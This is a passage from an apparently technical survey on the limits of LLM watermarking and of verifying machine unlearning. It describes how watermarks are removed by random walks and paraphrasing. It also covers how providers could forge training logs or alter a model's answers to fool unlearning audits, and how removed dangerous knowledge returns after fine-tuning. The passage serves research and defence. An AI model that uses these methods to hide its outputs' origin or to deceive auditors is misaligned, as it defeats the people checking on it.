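Suppose that the 200-token text from before has a fixed green list, and that every position has two equally good words, one green and one red. Each step picks a position at random and refills it with either word. After about 240 steps, 30 percent of positions are untouched, and z is about 2.1. After 1,000 steps, only one or two positions are untouched, and the walk has practically mixed. Mixing guarantees removal, but an attacker may not need it, because z falls below 4 after about 115 steps.

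Real text is harder to walk through because its parts depend on one another. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) imagine a prompt that asks for a story, with *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* as two good answers. Turning one into the other through small edits would produce muddled mixtures along the way, which a strict judge would reject. The good answers may therefore form separate groups that small edits cannot connect without a loss of quality.

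Zhang and colleagues concede that the walk fails when a prompt has only one good answer, but point out that nobody could watermark that answer either. They conclude that the walk should be possible wherever watermarking is. This doesn't quite follow, because although watermarking requires many good answers, the model writes each one from scratch, so small edits may not lead from one to another.

### The 2023 experiments

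Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks, using 200-token news texts from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. A weaker model proposed changes, and an automatic judge accepted or rejected them. GPT-4 then compared each successfully attacked text with its original. A preference score of −1 would mean that GPT-4 always strongly preferred the original, and a score of 0 would mean that it strongly preferred each version equally often or had no strong preferences.

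| Watermark | Average z before | Average z after | GPT-4 preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Unigram, a variant of KGW with a fixed green list | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| EXP, which preserves the model's average output distribution | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

The weaker model could not have written these texts alone. When it tried, GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's version in all 40 cases.

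The attack was somewhat less effective than the averages suggest. Zhang and colleagues chose enough steps to bring the average z below 1.645, a value that 5 percent of ordinary texts exceed. For KGW the average ended just below that value, so many individual texts were probably still above it, though most would have escaped a detector with a threshold of 4. The preference scores also exclude slight preferences, so they could miss a small but consistent loss of quality.

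The attack also worked on two image watermarks. For the default watermark in the Stable Diffusion series of image generators, it raised the average p-value, the probability that an unmarked image would show a signal at least as strong, from about 2 in 100,000 to 0.21. For Stable Signature, it raised the average p-value from about 6 in a million to 0.06. Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary because the model that altered the images was not much weaker than the one that made them. In *Watermarking in the Sand*, a blog post on the work, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) describe their text attack as a proof of concept that does not work perfectly or very efficiently.

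### Watermarks that provably survive some edits

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) proved a positive result in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*. Assuming only that one-way functions exist, they constructed a watermark that no efficient test can detect without the key, even after many queries to the model. The watermark also causes no loss of quality that someone could measure efficiently, because such a loss would reveal it.

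The general idea is to replace the random numbers that a model uses to choose its words. Suppose the model writes in bits, and the next bit should be 1 with probability 0.7. The program takes a seed bit. If the seed is 1, it writes 1. If the seed is 0, it writes 1 with probability 0.4. Over random seeds, the output is still 1 with probability 0.7, but it matches the seed 80 percent of the time. Someone who can reproduce the seeds will notice the matches, but the text will look ordinary to everyone else.

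In the 2023 construction, once the earlier text contains enough randomness, the program uses a secret key to derive its seeds from that text. Answers that the model was almost certain to give cannot carry the watermark. Christ and colleagues proved that some limit of this kind is unavoidable, because anyone could detect a watermark in answers with t bits of randomness with a number of queries exponential in t.

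The detector needs a long enough stretch of unaltered text, so edits scattered throughout an answer can defeat it. Christ and colleagues also proved that no undetectable watermark can be completely unremovable. Their attacker asks the model for one token at a time, supplying the answer so far with each query. Each token must follow nearly the same distribution as in the original model, or an outsider could detect the watermark by repeating the query. The assembled answer is therefore practically unwatermarked.

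This second removal theorem doesn't require a quality judge or a mixing condition, but it covers only undetectable watermarks, and the attacker must be able to specify how an answer begins. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, the attack would have raised the cost of an 8,000-token answer from $0.48 to about $960.

### Pseudorandom codes

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) shows how to make an undetectable watermark survive scattered changes. The seeds are drawn from a pseudorandom code, a set of strings that look random to anyone without the key but that the key holder can recognise even after many bits have changed.

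The key is a list of parity checks. Each check is a small set of positions whose bits add up to an even number in every string of the code, before any errors. In a random string, only about half the checks hold. If each bit is wrong with probability p and a check covers t positions, it holds with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2p)^t / 2

With p = 0.2 and t = 3, about 61 percent of checks hold, and a few hundred checks are enough to distinguish this from chance. With t = 10, only 50.3 percent hold, and the detector needs several hundred thousand checks.

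Small checks make the watermark robust, but an attacker can find them by trying every set of positions. A string of n bits has about n^3 sets of three positions. Christ and Gunn therefore let t, the number of positions in each check, grow like log n, so the search takes about n^(log n) steps. That is more than polynomial, but it leaves the same thin security margin as planted clique.

Their proof rests on learning parity with noise (LPN), the version of LWE modulo 2. Either LPN must be hard even for attackers who can take about 2^(√n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent, or both LPN and planted XOR must be hard for polynomial-time attackers. Planted XOR asks whether a random-looking set of strings satisfies a hidden small parity check. In an earlier version, Christ and Gunn assumed that planted XOR was hard at parameters where an attack already existed. They chose other parameters after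 a reviewer pointed this out.

If the text is long enough and contains enough randomness, the resulting watermark survives random substitutions at any fixed rate below one half. If the text also has few repeated words, the watermark survives the random deletion of any fixed share of it.

Later work accounts for the fact that attackers do not choose their edits at random. Golowich and Moitra (2024) designed a watermark that survives a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions chosen by an adversary, but it needs far more randomness per word than real text has. Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, removed that requirement. Their watermark survives edits by an attacker who knows the detection key and has unlimited computing power, as long as the edits affect at most a small fixed share of the text.

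That share can be very small. If each token contains α bits of randomness, the guaranteed share is about α^7, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For α = 0.5, α^7 is less than 1 percent. The watermark's undetectability also depends on a new assumption, the permuted codes conjecture. Under this conjecture, the strings of certain standard codes look random after someone secretly shuffles their positions and relabels the symbols at each position, then adds noise. The 2025 paper shows that omitting any of these three steps can make the strings easy to recognise.

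| Watermark | Assumption | Changes it survives | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and colleagues, 2023 | One-way functions exist | Cropping to a passage with enough randomness | Scattered edits |
| Christ and Gunn | LPN is very hard, or LPN and planted XOR are both hard | Random substitutions and deletions | Quasi-polynomial search can reveal it |
| Golowich and Moitra | Certain very simple functions look random | A fixed share of edits chosen by an adversary | Needs unrealistically random text |
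| Christ and colleagues, 2025 | A variant of the permuted codes conjecture | A small fixed share of edits, even by someone with the key | New assumption and a very small guaranteed share |

*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) shows that pseudorandom codes are both necessary and sufficient for robust, undetectable watermarks, so any limit on the codes also limits the watermarks. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) describes the theory of codes that survive insertions and deletions as still "far from satisfactory".

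### Why the theorems do not conflict

The positive results assume a limit on how much of the text the attacker changes, while the removal theorem limits only how much quality the text loses. Zhang and colleagues' attacker succeeds if he produces a completely different essay that would get the same grade. A code's guarantee doesn't cover that essay, because too much of the text has changed.

The removal attack is consistent with the existence of codes that tolerate substitution rates below one half. Replacing a bit at random leaves it unchanged half the time, so replacing every bit gives an error rate of one half. Replacing 95 percent of the bits gives a rate of 47.5 percent, so in principle a long enough text stays recognisable as watermarked. The removal attack continues until almost nothing in the text depends on the original, and then no code can help. Christ and colleagues similarly note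 in their 2025 paper that a strong enough attacker can always write an unwatermarked answer himself.

*CLUE-MARK* (2024) presents an image watermark based on CLWE and contains a separate proof that no watermarking scheme can be undetectable, recognise its own images, reject unrelated ones, and survive every quality-preserving change all at once. Roughly, undetectability makes an image marked with one key as good as an image marked with another, so swapping them preserves quality. For the first watermark to survive the swap, its detector would have to accept an image that never carried it.

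Robust watermarks are also used to prove limits on filters that rewrite prompts, but the removal theorem's practical relevance depends on how well its attack works in practice.

### Testing the mixing condition

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the conditions directly. They used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to write watermarked essays, news articles and stories, then ran random walks on these texts with seven kinds of edits, from single words to whole documents. The watermarks were KGW, SIR and Adaptive, the last two of which take the meaning of the preceding text into account.

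Nobody can compute the mixing time for a set of texts this large, so the team tested whether the text at the end of a walk still showed where the walk had started. They took two answers to the same prompt, ran a walk from one of them, and asked a language model which of the two the resulting text came from. If the walk had mixed completely, the model would be right half the time. In 4,555 tests, including some with walks of 1,000 steps, Llama identified the origin in 98.8 percent of cases, and two OpenAI models identified it in the rest.

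These walks had clearly not mixed, so the theorem does not guarantee that they removed the watermark. However, a text's origin can stay recognisable after the watermark is gone, because an essay can keep its topic and structure while losing the slight excess of green words. In the same study, sentence-level edits removed the SIR watermark from 75 percent of texts, although the origin was still recognisable every time. The traceability test undermines the proof's main condition, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a real attack will work.

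### Testing the judges

The team then tested the assumption that an attacker can judge quality. Human annotators compared 795 edited texts with the originals, and the researchers measured how well automatic judges reproduced the annotators' verdicts. The best judge was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, with an F1 score of 77.4 percent, which the paper's abstract incorrectly calls accuracy. The F1 score combines the share of a judge's approvals that are correct with the share of good edits it approves. About a quarter of the edits this judge approved had lowered the quality, according to the annotators.

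Such errors matter more in a long walk because each accepted mistake becomes the starting point for the next edit. Zhang and colleagues had argued that a model that can write good answers should also be able to recognise them. In these tests, the model that wrote the texts scored only 66.9 percent as a judge before fine-tuning, even with instructions adapted to the task.

### How often the walks succeeded

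Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a watermark as removed if the final detection score was no more than two standard deviations above the average for unwatermarked text. Annotators reviewed up to 20 successful cases for each combination of watermark and edit type, and the researchers reduced the success rate by the share of texts that had become worse. For each watermark, the table shows the edit type with the highest adjusted success rate.

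| Watermark | Most successful edits | Watermark removed (%) | Removed without loss of quality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Whole documents | 45.2 | 18.1 |
| SIR | Single sentences | 74.7 | 48.6 |
| KGW | Short spans | 32.4 | 22.7 |
| Average over all 21 combinations | | 26.1 | 10.5 |

The averages the paper emphasises include combinations that almost never worked, such as changing single words in texts with the Adaptive watermark. An attacker who had tried several methods would choose a better one, so 18 to 49 percent is a fairer estimate of the success rate. Before the quality review, an attacker who could also consult the detector and stop at the best moment would remove 36 percent of watermarks on average, instead of 26 percent.

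The human review may also be too strict. Annotators compared two texts and could prefer either or call a tie, and any preference for the original counted as a loss of quality. People often prefer one of two equally good texts, so even a perfect attack would fail some comparisons. The samples were also small, and the figure for SIR, for example, is based on 13 of 20 texts passing review.

GPT-4o was the best available judge but was too expensive for attacks with many steps, so the team chose a cheaper one with an F1 score of 69.8 percent. Even with the cheaper judge, one kind of whole-document edit took 213 seconds per step, or about six hours for 100 steps.

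The experiments show that this version of the attack is unreliable, but they do not refute the theorem, which holds only under its assumptions. Vaikuntanathan's *Cryptography and AI* cites both papers and still lists the existence of unremovable watermarks as an open problem.

### Recent tests of text and image watermarks

Ordinary paraphrasing, which involves no long random walk, has removed watermarks more reliably in several recent tests. The most relevant tests cover SynthID, a watermark Google has deployed.

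*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested whether watermarks could serve as evidence in court. Paraphrasing removed SynthID from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had found it, and removed KGW and Unigram from every text in which they had been detected. Before paraphrasing, the SynthID detector recognised only 20 percent of the SynthID texts and classified the rest as uncertain. It had a false alarm rate of 5.4 percent.

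These tests used the SynthID configuration in MarkLLM, an open-source toolkit, and it may perform differently from Google's own system. The low initial detection rate suggests the settings did not suit the task. In the experiments in *SAMark* (2026), detectors found SynthID in at least 99 percent of unaltered texts at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

But SynthID also did badly on paraphrased text in those experiments, with a detection rate of 23.8 percent against one paraphraser and 10.4 percent against a stronger one. The forensic study cites a separate 2025 test in which detection fell to about 50 percent after paraphrasing and 23 percent after translation.

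*OpenMarkX* (2025) tested two watermarks for openly available models against rewriting by a 9-billion-parameter model. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1 percent, the detectors recognised 25 and 32 percent of passages after one rewrite, and 12 and 17 percent after three. When the attacker also had secret information about the watermark, the detectors recognised 0 and 3 percent.

These results differ from those of the random walks partly because researchers define removal differently. The forensic study counted a watermark as lost as soon as the detector's verdict changed from detected to uncertain, whereas Harel-Canada and colleagues required a score in the normal range for unwatermarked text. Their walks also rejected every edit that failed the judge's check, while a single paraphrase keeps whatever the model writes. The studies used different texts, paraphrasers and thresholds, so their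 percentages are not directly comparable. Still, given the recent results, it is hard to argue that watermarks based on word choice are secure just because random walks mix slowly.

For images, *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* uses a pseudorandom code to choose the random starting point from which a diffusion model develops a picture. In its tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the watermark was robust and did not measurably reduce image quality. But Christ and colleagues (2025) point out that the most robust version uses parity checks of only three positions, so an attacker can recover the key in about n^3 steps and then remove the watermark with much smaller changes to the image. These experiments, like those of Zhang and colleagues, used openly available image generators, so they do not establish how well a company's private image watermark would resist attack.

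### Whether better models help the attacker

Edelman and colleagues expect removal to become easier as models improve. They argue that stronger models give attackers new ways to judge and alter text but do not make watermarks easier to embed. A quality judge needs to output only a yes or no, or a single number, which is too short to carry a watermark, so the attacker could use the watermarked model itself as the judge.

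Zhang and colleagues add a thought experiment. Suppose a prompt has N good answers, and the attacker also requires the answer to meet an arbitrary condition that only about one in N satisfies. A model that can follow this instruction has only about one answer to choose from, which leaves no room for a watermark. The argument works only if the model can find that answer without trying many others. If the condition were on the answer's cryptographic hash, the model would have to try about N answers, which would be infeasible even if N were only 2^100, however well the model could write. The condition therefore has to be one that the model can plan for as it writes, and Zhang and colleagues allow for simple conditions.

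Limited evidence suggests that better models will make better judges, which would help attackers. Fine-tuning clearly improved the judges in Harel-Canada and colleagues' tests, which used models from 2025 or earlier. However, some reward models with high scores on a public benchmark did worse than simpler judges. A more accurate judge would also leave the mixing problem unsolved. If it rejected more of the intermediate texts, it could split the set of good answers into even more disconnected groups.

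Better rewriting models have already made some watermarks harder to detect, cutting SynthID's detection rate from 23.8 to 10.4 percent. In the same comparison, SAMark's own watermark, which is carried by the meaning of the text instead of individual words, was almost as easy to detect after the stronger paraphrase. Progress can therefore help defenders too, contrary to the claim that it favours only the attacker. But a paraphraser is supposed to preserve meaning, while the attacker in the removal theorem can change it. Tests with paraphrasers therefore do not show that a watermark in the meaning would survive an attacker willing to submit a different essay.

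Progress in unwatermarked models may matter more than either of the theorem's conditions. The theorem concerns an attacker who has no model comparable to the watermarked one. Once a freely available model can write an equally good essay, he can use that instead and has no watermark to remove. Watermarks can still identify output that nobody has tried to disguise, and Edelman and colleagues suggest using them this way to keep AI-generated text from accidentally becoming training data.

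## Checking that a model has unlearned data

Unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it no longer reflects some of its training data. It is hard to do, and proving that it worked is harder. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand that their personal data be deleted, and developers may also want to remove copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge. The surest method, exact unlearning, is to train a new model from scratch without the data. This is usually too expensive for large models, so developers use approximate methods, which adjust the existing weights to try to get roughly the model that retraining would have produced.

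Unlearning can have different goals. A patient who asks a hospital to delete a record wants that record to have no influence on the hospital's model. A developer who removes instructions for growing a pathogen wants the model to lose a capability, and deleting a few documents will not achieve this if other documents teach the same thing. In either case, outsiders may want evidence of the deletion. The main impossibility result is about this evidence, which a developer may be unable to give even after doing everything correctly.

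### Different data, the same weights

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model's final weights cannot prove whether its developer used a particular record, because different data can produce the same weights.

The smallest example is a model with one weight, w, which predicts wx for an input x. Its squared error on a record (x, y) is (wx − y)², and the gradient is 2x(wx − y). At w = 0, the gradient is −2xy, so the records (1, 2) and (2, 1) both give −4. If training starts there with a learning rate of 0.1, one step on either record moves w to 0.4. Someone who sees only the final weight can't tell which record the developer used.

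This is a problem of non-identifiability rather than computational hardness. The weight does not contain the information, so unlimited computing power would not recover it, and the argument needs no cryptographic assumption. By contrast, the CLWE backdoors described earlier do leave a trace in the weights, but no efficient test can find it.

The example works for only one step. At w = 0.4 the two gradients are −3.2 and −0.8, so a developer who wanted to hide the use of (1, 2) would need a different substitute for the next step. The example also depends on the model being so simple. If the prediction is wx + b, with b starting at 0, the gradients for b differ, at −4 for the first record and −2 for the second. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) proved that in a standard fully connected classifier, no two different records give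 exactly the same gradient.

But developers usually train on batches of records and average the gradients, which brings the ambiguity back. In the model with b, the batch (1, 2), (3, 2) and the batch (0, 2), (4, 2) have no record in common, but both give average gradients of −8 for w and −4 for b.

### Forged training records

A developer could offer a log of the whole training run as evidence, including the weights after every step and the batch that produced them. A verifier would recompute each step and check that the result matches the log. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, so the verifier would accept any error below some tolerance.

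A developer can forge a log by replacing every batch that contains the deleted record with one that does not, while leaving all the weights unchanged. If each replacement gives nearly the same update as the original batch, the log passes. The developer can then claim to have retrained without the record, although the model has not changed.

Thudi and colleagues proved that such replacements exist under certain conditions. The average update over b randomly drawn records has a variance b times smaller than the update from a single record. With large enough batches, all the averages are therefore close to the same mean, and almost any batch can stand in for any other. Let σ² be the largest variance of a single-record update during training, and let q = σ²/(bε²). The probability that one random dataset can forge another, with an error of at most 2ε at every step, is at least

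((1 − q)(1 − qⁿ))^(mα)

Here n is the number of available replacement batches, m is the maximum number of training steps, and α is the number of different logs that the original dataset could produce. As b grows and the other quantities stay fixed, the probability approaches 1.

If the tolerance is 2 percent of σ and the developer wants to forge a single log of 1,000 steps, each batch must contain about 14 million records for the formula to guarantee even odds of success. In practice, forgers can succeed with smaller batches, because they can search for a good replacement instead of relying on a random one.

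The paper's main theorem is also only an existence result. It applies when a developer can choose the batch size and keep collecting data. For any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is then part of some larger dataset that the developer could forge using a completely separate one. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown what these datasets look like. Their definition treats any choice of batches as legitimate, whereas an honest developer would normally choose them at random. A verifier who knew how the developer had chosen the batches would have evidence that the theorem does not account for.

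In experiments with a small classifier of handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues replaced batches of 1,000 images with other batches, and the error was about 10^-6. Even when they drew the replacements from only a sixtieth of the data, the error stayed below 10^-4. They concluded that forging is practical, and that the only meaningful claim a developer can make is that it followed a particular unlearning procedure. A common definition of approximate unlearning requires weights close to those that training without the record could have produced, so if forging is possible, a developer can meet this definition by doing nothing.

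### Forging errors and hardware errors

Whether a verifier would notice an error of 10^-6 depends on how large an error honest recomputation produces. Suliman and colleagues measured this by recomputing training steps ten times for four small models trained on tables, images and text, and recording the largest differences. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same graphics processor, the differences were at most about 10^-6. For the type of digit classifier that Thudi and colleagues had used, they were about 10^-8, so the errors in the forgeries that had looked practical were about a hundred times larger than those caused by the hardware.

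Suliman and colleagues then ran the published forging attacks on their own logs. When the forger had to replace every record in a batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than those from hardware. Replacing a single record in a large batch was easier, but the errors still ranged from about 10 times to nearly 100,000 times the hardware error.

The error depended mainly on how well the model already predicted the record. A well-predicted record has a small gradient, so replacing it hardly changes the average. But training normally passes through the data many times, and the forger has to replace the record on every pass, including early ones when the model still predicts it badly. Suliman and colleagues conclude that an informed verifier can easily detect the existing attacks.

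The margin is much smaller for bfloat16, a low-precision number format that developers often use to train large models. Hardware errors rose to as much as 6 × 10^-4. Errors from forgeries that replaced one record in 100 came closest to the hardware errors, and some were no larger. The largest model had 5.7 million parameters, so the results don't show how easy it would be to detect forgeries in the log of a large language model.

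Verifiers also have to choose a tolerance without knowing exactly how much error to expect. Suppose a verifier measures errors of 10^-8 on its own processor and sets the tolerance to that value. An honest log from another type of processor may differ by up to 10^-6, and the verifier would reject it. Raising the tolerance avoids this but makes forgery easier. Suliman and colleagues found no error when they used the original hardware and software, with settings that fix the order of the calculations. Under those conditions a verifier could demand an exact match, as Baluta and colleagues had proposed, but the original hardware is not always available.

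An exact forgery would pass even this test. For fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues proved that any large enough batch has infinitely many alternatives with exactly the same gradient. If the images have 784 pixels and the first layer has 100 neurons, a batch of 115 images is large enough. However, the proof allows pixels to take any value, while real images use whole numbers from 0 to 255. Nobody knows an efficient way to find an alternative made of valid images, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible. If they are right, computational hardness protects the verifier from exact forgeries, but they offer no reduction from a better-studied problem.

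### What a dishonest provider can keep

*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines two kinds of check. In a backdoor check, data owners add marked records with false labels to the training data, later ask the provider to delete them, and test whether the mark still produces the false label. In a reproducing check, the provider supplies a log of the retraining, and the verifier recomputes the logged steps.

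They describe two ways to cheat:

- In dishonest retraining, the provider really does retrain without the deleted records, but chooses the remaining data so that each update resembles one the deleted records would have caused. The log is genuine, so the verifier finds no error in it.
- In log forging, the provider alters the log of the original training run, which is much quicker. The altered log passes only if the verifier tolerates some error.

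The table shows results for CIFAR-10 photographs after a tenth of the training images were deleted. The scores are F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The backdoor checks were separate experiments on the same type of data.

| Model | Reproducing check | Backdoor check | Score on deleted images | Score on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing deleted | Not applicable | Fails | 100.0 | 85.3 |
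| Honest retraining | Passes | Passes | 83.6 | 83.1 |
| Dishonest retraining | Passes without error | Passes | 83.8 | 83.1 |
| Log forging | Passes with some tolerance | Fails | 100.0 | 85.2 |

Dishonest retraining passed both checks, but it kept almost nothing that honest retraining would have lost. It also took slightly longer, so in this case the provider would gain neither accuracy nor time. It kept more on handwritten digits, scoring 98.2 on deleted images, compared with 96.4 after honest retraining. Zhang and colleagues report a much larger benefit when the deletions fall unevenly across classes. But the faster version of their method scored 67.3 on new CIFAR-10 images, compared with 65.2 for honest retraining, a difference smaller than either standard deviation (4 and 6 points).

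The theorem shows that dishonest retraining gets close to a point where small changes to the weights would hardly reduce the average error on the original data, including the deleted records. How close it gets depends on how similar each deleted record is to a remaining record of the same class. If the records are very similar, an honestly retrained model may get just as close. The theorem doesn't establish that more information survives dishonest retraining.

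Log forging keeps nearly everything, but it is much easier to catch. It fails the backdoor check, and it also produced errors of up to about 10^-3 in most steps. Suliman and colleagues tested a closely related attack and found that its errors were far larger than those caused by hardware. Comparing errors would not catch dishonest retraining, because every step in the retraining log is correct.

The results show that passing these checks doesn't prove that a provider is honest, but they don't establish that a provider can pass both and still keep most of what the model learned from the deleted data.

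### Checks that rely on the model's answers

Most users can only send queries to a model, and the provider controls the answers. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) changed a model's responses but left its internal representations unchanged. This deception succeeded against output-based checks about 97 percent of the time. Their own check compares the internal representations of the original and supposedly unlearned models, and it was right in 95 to 99 percent of cases. It rejected over 99 percent of the deceptive models, but these had unchanged representations, which the check is designed to detect. We therefore cannot infer from this figure how the check would perform against a provider who altered the representations too.

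Even when a provider does not tamper with the answers, an audit by queries can compromise privacy. *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) considers a provider who computes the right correction to the weights but applies only part of it. An auditor can detect this only with queries whose answers would differ between the full and the partial correction. The paper proves that such queries can also reveal whether other records are still in the training data. The effect is strongest for records that influence the model in nearly the same direction as the deleted ones. If a hospital deleted one patient's record, for example, a query sensitive enough to confirm this might also reveal that similar patients' records are still in the training data.

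The proof covers convex models, such as logistic regression, whose training error has a single lowest point. Tang and colleagues found the same tension in experiments with other models. As with forging, the limit comes from how much information the answers contain, not from the auditor's computing power.

Providers could also deliberately add a signal for auditors. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven unlearning methods for language models. None of them simultaneously forgot the data, preserved other abilities, resisted attempts to identify training records, and gave users evidence of deletion. The paper proposes training the model to treat deleted and retained records measurably differently, with the difference hidden from ordinary users but visible to an auditor with internal access. But a dishonest provider could presumably train such a difference into a model without removing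 the influence of the deleted records.

### Proving the procedure

Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, avoid inspecting the model. Their provider instead gives a cryptographic proof of having followed an agreed procedure, much like the proofs of honest training that could protect customers from some backdoors. It works as follows:

1. The provider publishes hashes, short codes that commit it to a particular dataset and model. Each record includes an identifier for the user who supplied it.
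2. Whenever the provider trains on new records, it proves that the new model results from running the agreed algorithm on the committed data.
3. When a user requests a deletion, the provider moves the record from the list of training data to a list of deleted data. It updates the model and proves that it used the agreed unlearning method.
4. The user receives a short proof that the record is on the deleted list. Later training proofs must show that no new record is on that list, so the provider can't quietly put the same record back.

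This scheme is secure if nobody can find two inputs with the same hash or produce a valid proof of a false statement. The provider can no longer pass the check by forging the weights alone, because it also has to account for the computation that produced them.

Proving and checking were slow even for tiny models. Proving that a linear model had been trained on 100 records of 10 numbers each took about four and a half minutes, and checking the proof took over a minute and a half. For a network with four hidden neurons, the proof took 24 minutes and the check almost seven. Proving that 10 records had been deleted from the linear model took another five minutes when the deletion was done by retraining, and 53 seconds when it was done by an approximate method. Eisenhofer and colleagues did not try to make the proofs faster, and they expect advances in verifiable computation to help. Still, the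 proving time grew in proportion to the amount of data, and a language model has billions of weights instead of a few dozen.

A valid proof also leaves some ways to cheat. A provider could add a deleted record again under another user's name. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem open, because another user may honestly have supplied the same data. The provider could also keep the old model and secretly use it to answer queries, unless someone checks that the model answering queries is the one the proof covers. If the agreed method is approximate, the proof shows that the provider applied it, but doesn't show that the model has unlearned the data.

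Verification can also miss dishonest retraining, since it uses only permitted data and every step is correct. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes to address this by having a verifiable random function select the batches instead of the provider, which anyone can check. With 256 records, one of them deleted, and batches of 10, a provider who can choose freely has about 2.7 × 10^17 possible batches. With public randomness, there are only 26 in each pass through the data. The paper shows that this makes a successful forgery much less likely, but does not prove that the remaining probability is negligible.

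Public randomness does not help if the data contain a near-duplicate of the deleted record, because training will use the duplicate anyway. Wang and colleagues have the provider prove, for each record in a batch, whether its gradient is suspiciously close to that of the deleted one. It is less clear what the provider should do with a similar record, since it may belong to someone else who wants it to stay, and a malicious user could request deletions just to force other people's data out of the model. A patient might reasonably accept that a model still reflects another patient's similar record, but a developer trying to remove a dangerous capability could not accept a model that keeps the capability because similar data remain.

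None of these papers derives an impossibility result for unlearning checks from a cryptographic assumption. The negative results of Thudi and colleagues and of Tang and colleagues do not depend on cryptographic assumptions at all. Eisenhofer and colleagues need such assumptions, but use them to show what a verifier can achieve.

### Audits of unlearning methods

An honest developer may simply want to know whether an unlearning method works. The results of two audits from mid-2026 match for some methods and conflict for others.

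*Auditing Machine Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods on six datasets, using an audit that needs no retrained model for comparison. Methods based on retraining or fine-tuning passed. Methods that reverse training by raising the model's error on the deleted data failed to remove the data and damaged the model. Methods that estimate each record's effect from the curvature of the error also failed, including some with a formal certificate. One possible reason is that such certificates often assume a convex model, and neural networks are not convex.

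*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) instead estimates a parameter, ε, that measures how much the unlearned model can differ from one trained without the data. Apart from a small allowance for rare events, no outcome may be more than e^ε times as likely with one model as with the other. Suppose an attacker correctly identifies 50 percent of deleted records as former training data, but wrongly says the same of only 1 percent of records the model never saw. The ratio is 50, so ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9, and a method claimed to guarantee ε = 1 has failed. If the attacker does badly, ε could still be large, because a different attack might do better.

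In this audit, two methods with rigorous guarantees passed, while curvature-based methods and several others without such guarantees did badly. One of those others was fine-tuning on the remaining data, the type of method that passed in the audit by Ye and colleagues. The two audits use different tests, which may explain the disagreement. Ye and colleagues report that unlearning can succeed even when the records remain in the original dataset. This suggests that their audit measures whether the model still shows knowledge of the records, not whether the developer used them. A more sensitive attack could still find traces of the records in a model that passes their test.

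### Whether unlearned knowledge returns

Unlearning checks for language models often test whether some knowledge or capability is gone. Relearning tests train the model a little further and check whether the old answers come back. If they return after much less training than it would take to teach them from scratch, the knowledge was probably suppressed rather than removed.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had supposedly lost dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. After modest retraining, accuracy on questions about these subjects rose by 27 percentage points for a method called RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representations of the forgotten topic, and by 30 points for a variant of RMU. Some other versions recovered little, but only because unlearning had wrecked their general behaviour, so a test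 that measured relearning alone would have counted them as successes.

Further training can restore unlearned information even if the new text doesn't contain it. *BLUR* (2025) describes models that had unlearned biosecurity knowledge from medical articles and regained some of it after fine-tuning on harmless general text. A company that adapted such a model for customer service could therefore accidentally undo some of the unlearning. *BLUR* concluded that relearning depends most on how closely the new text is related to the forgotten topic. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) disputes this. In its experiments, text about the people in the forgotten data did not restore the forgotten answers when it was in a different format, but questions and answers about other people in the original format did. One explanation is that unlearning had mostly taught the model not to answer questions in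 that format.

Other tests retrain the model on the forgotten data, and their results are easy to misread. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on a benchmark about invented authors, where the next best method scored 0.83. Both methods scored worse after one pass of retraining on the forgotten data. But a model that had never seen those data would also learn something from them, so the decline alone does not show that any knowledge had survived. The test needs a model trained from the start without the data as a baseline.

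*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes such a baseline. Models treated with several standard methods quickly recovered the forgotten answers. The paper's own method resisted better but fell short of full retraining. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports better results. Its models unlearned a tenth of their training data and were then trained again on a tenth of that portion. The test measured how short a prompt the model needed to reproduce the rest of an answer. The best version stayed close to the baseline throughout, so easy relearning is a weakness of many current methods, not an unavoidable result of editing weights. But the comparison covers only one relearning attack, and a longer or better-chosen one might recover more.

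Researchers also disagree about how hard an audit should probe. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) calls current audits superficial, because a model can stop giving an answer while still holding the information internally. But *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Szyller and colleagues, 2025) criticises tests that feed the model optimised numerical inputs in place of words. If an auditor searches hard enough for an input that produces a particular sentence, the sentence may come from the search and not from the model's memory. Running the same search on a model that never had the data would reveal this, but for a large language model that means retraining from scratch, which approximate unlearning is supposed to avoid.

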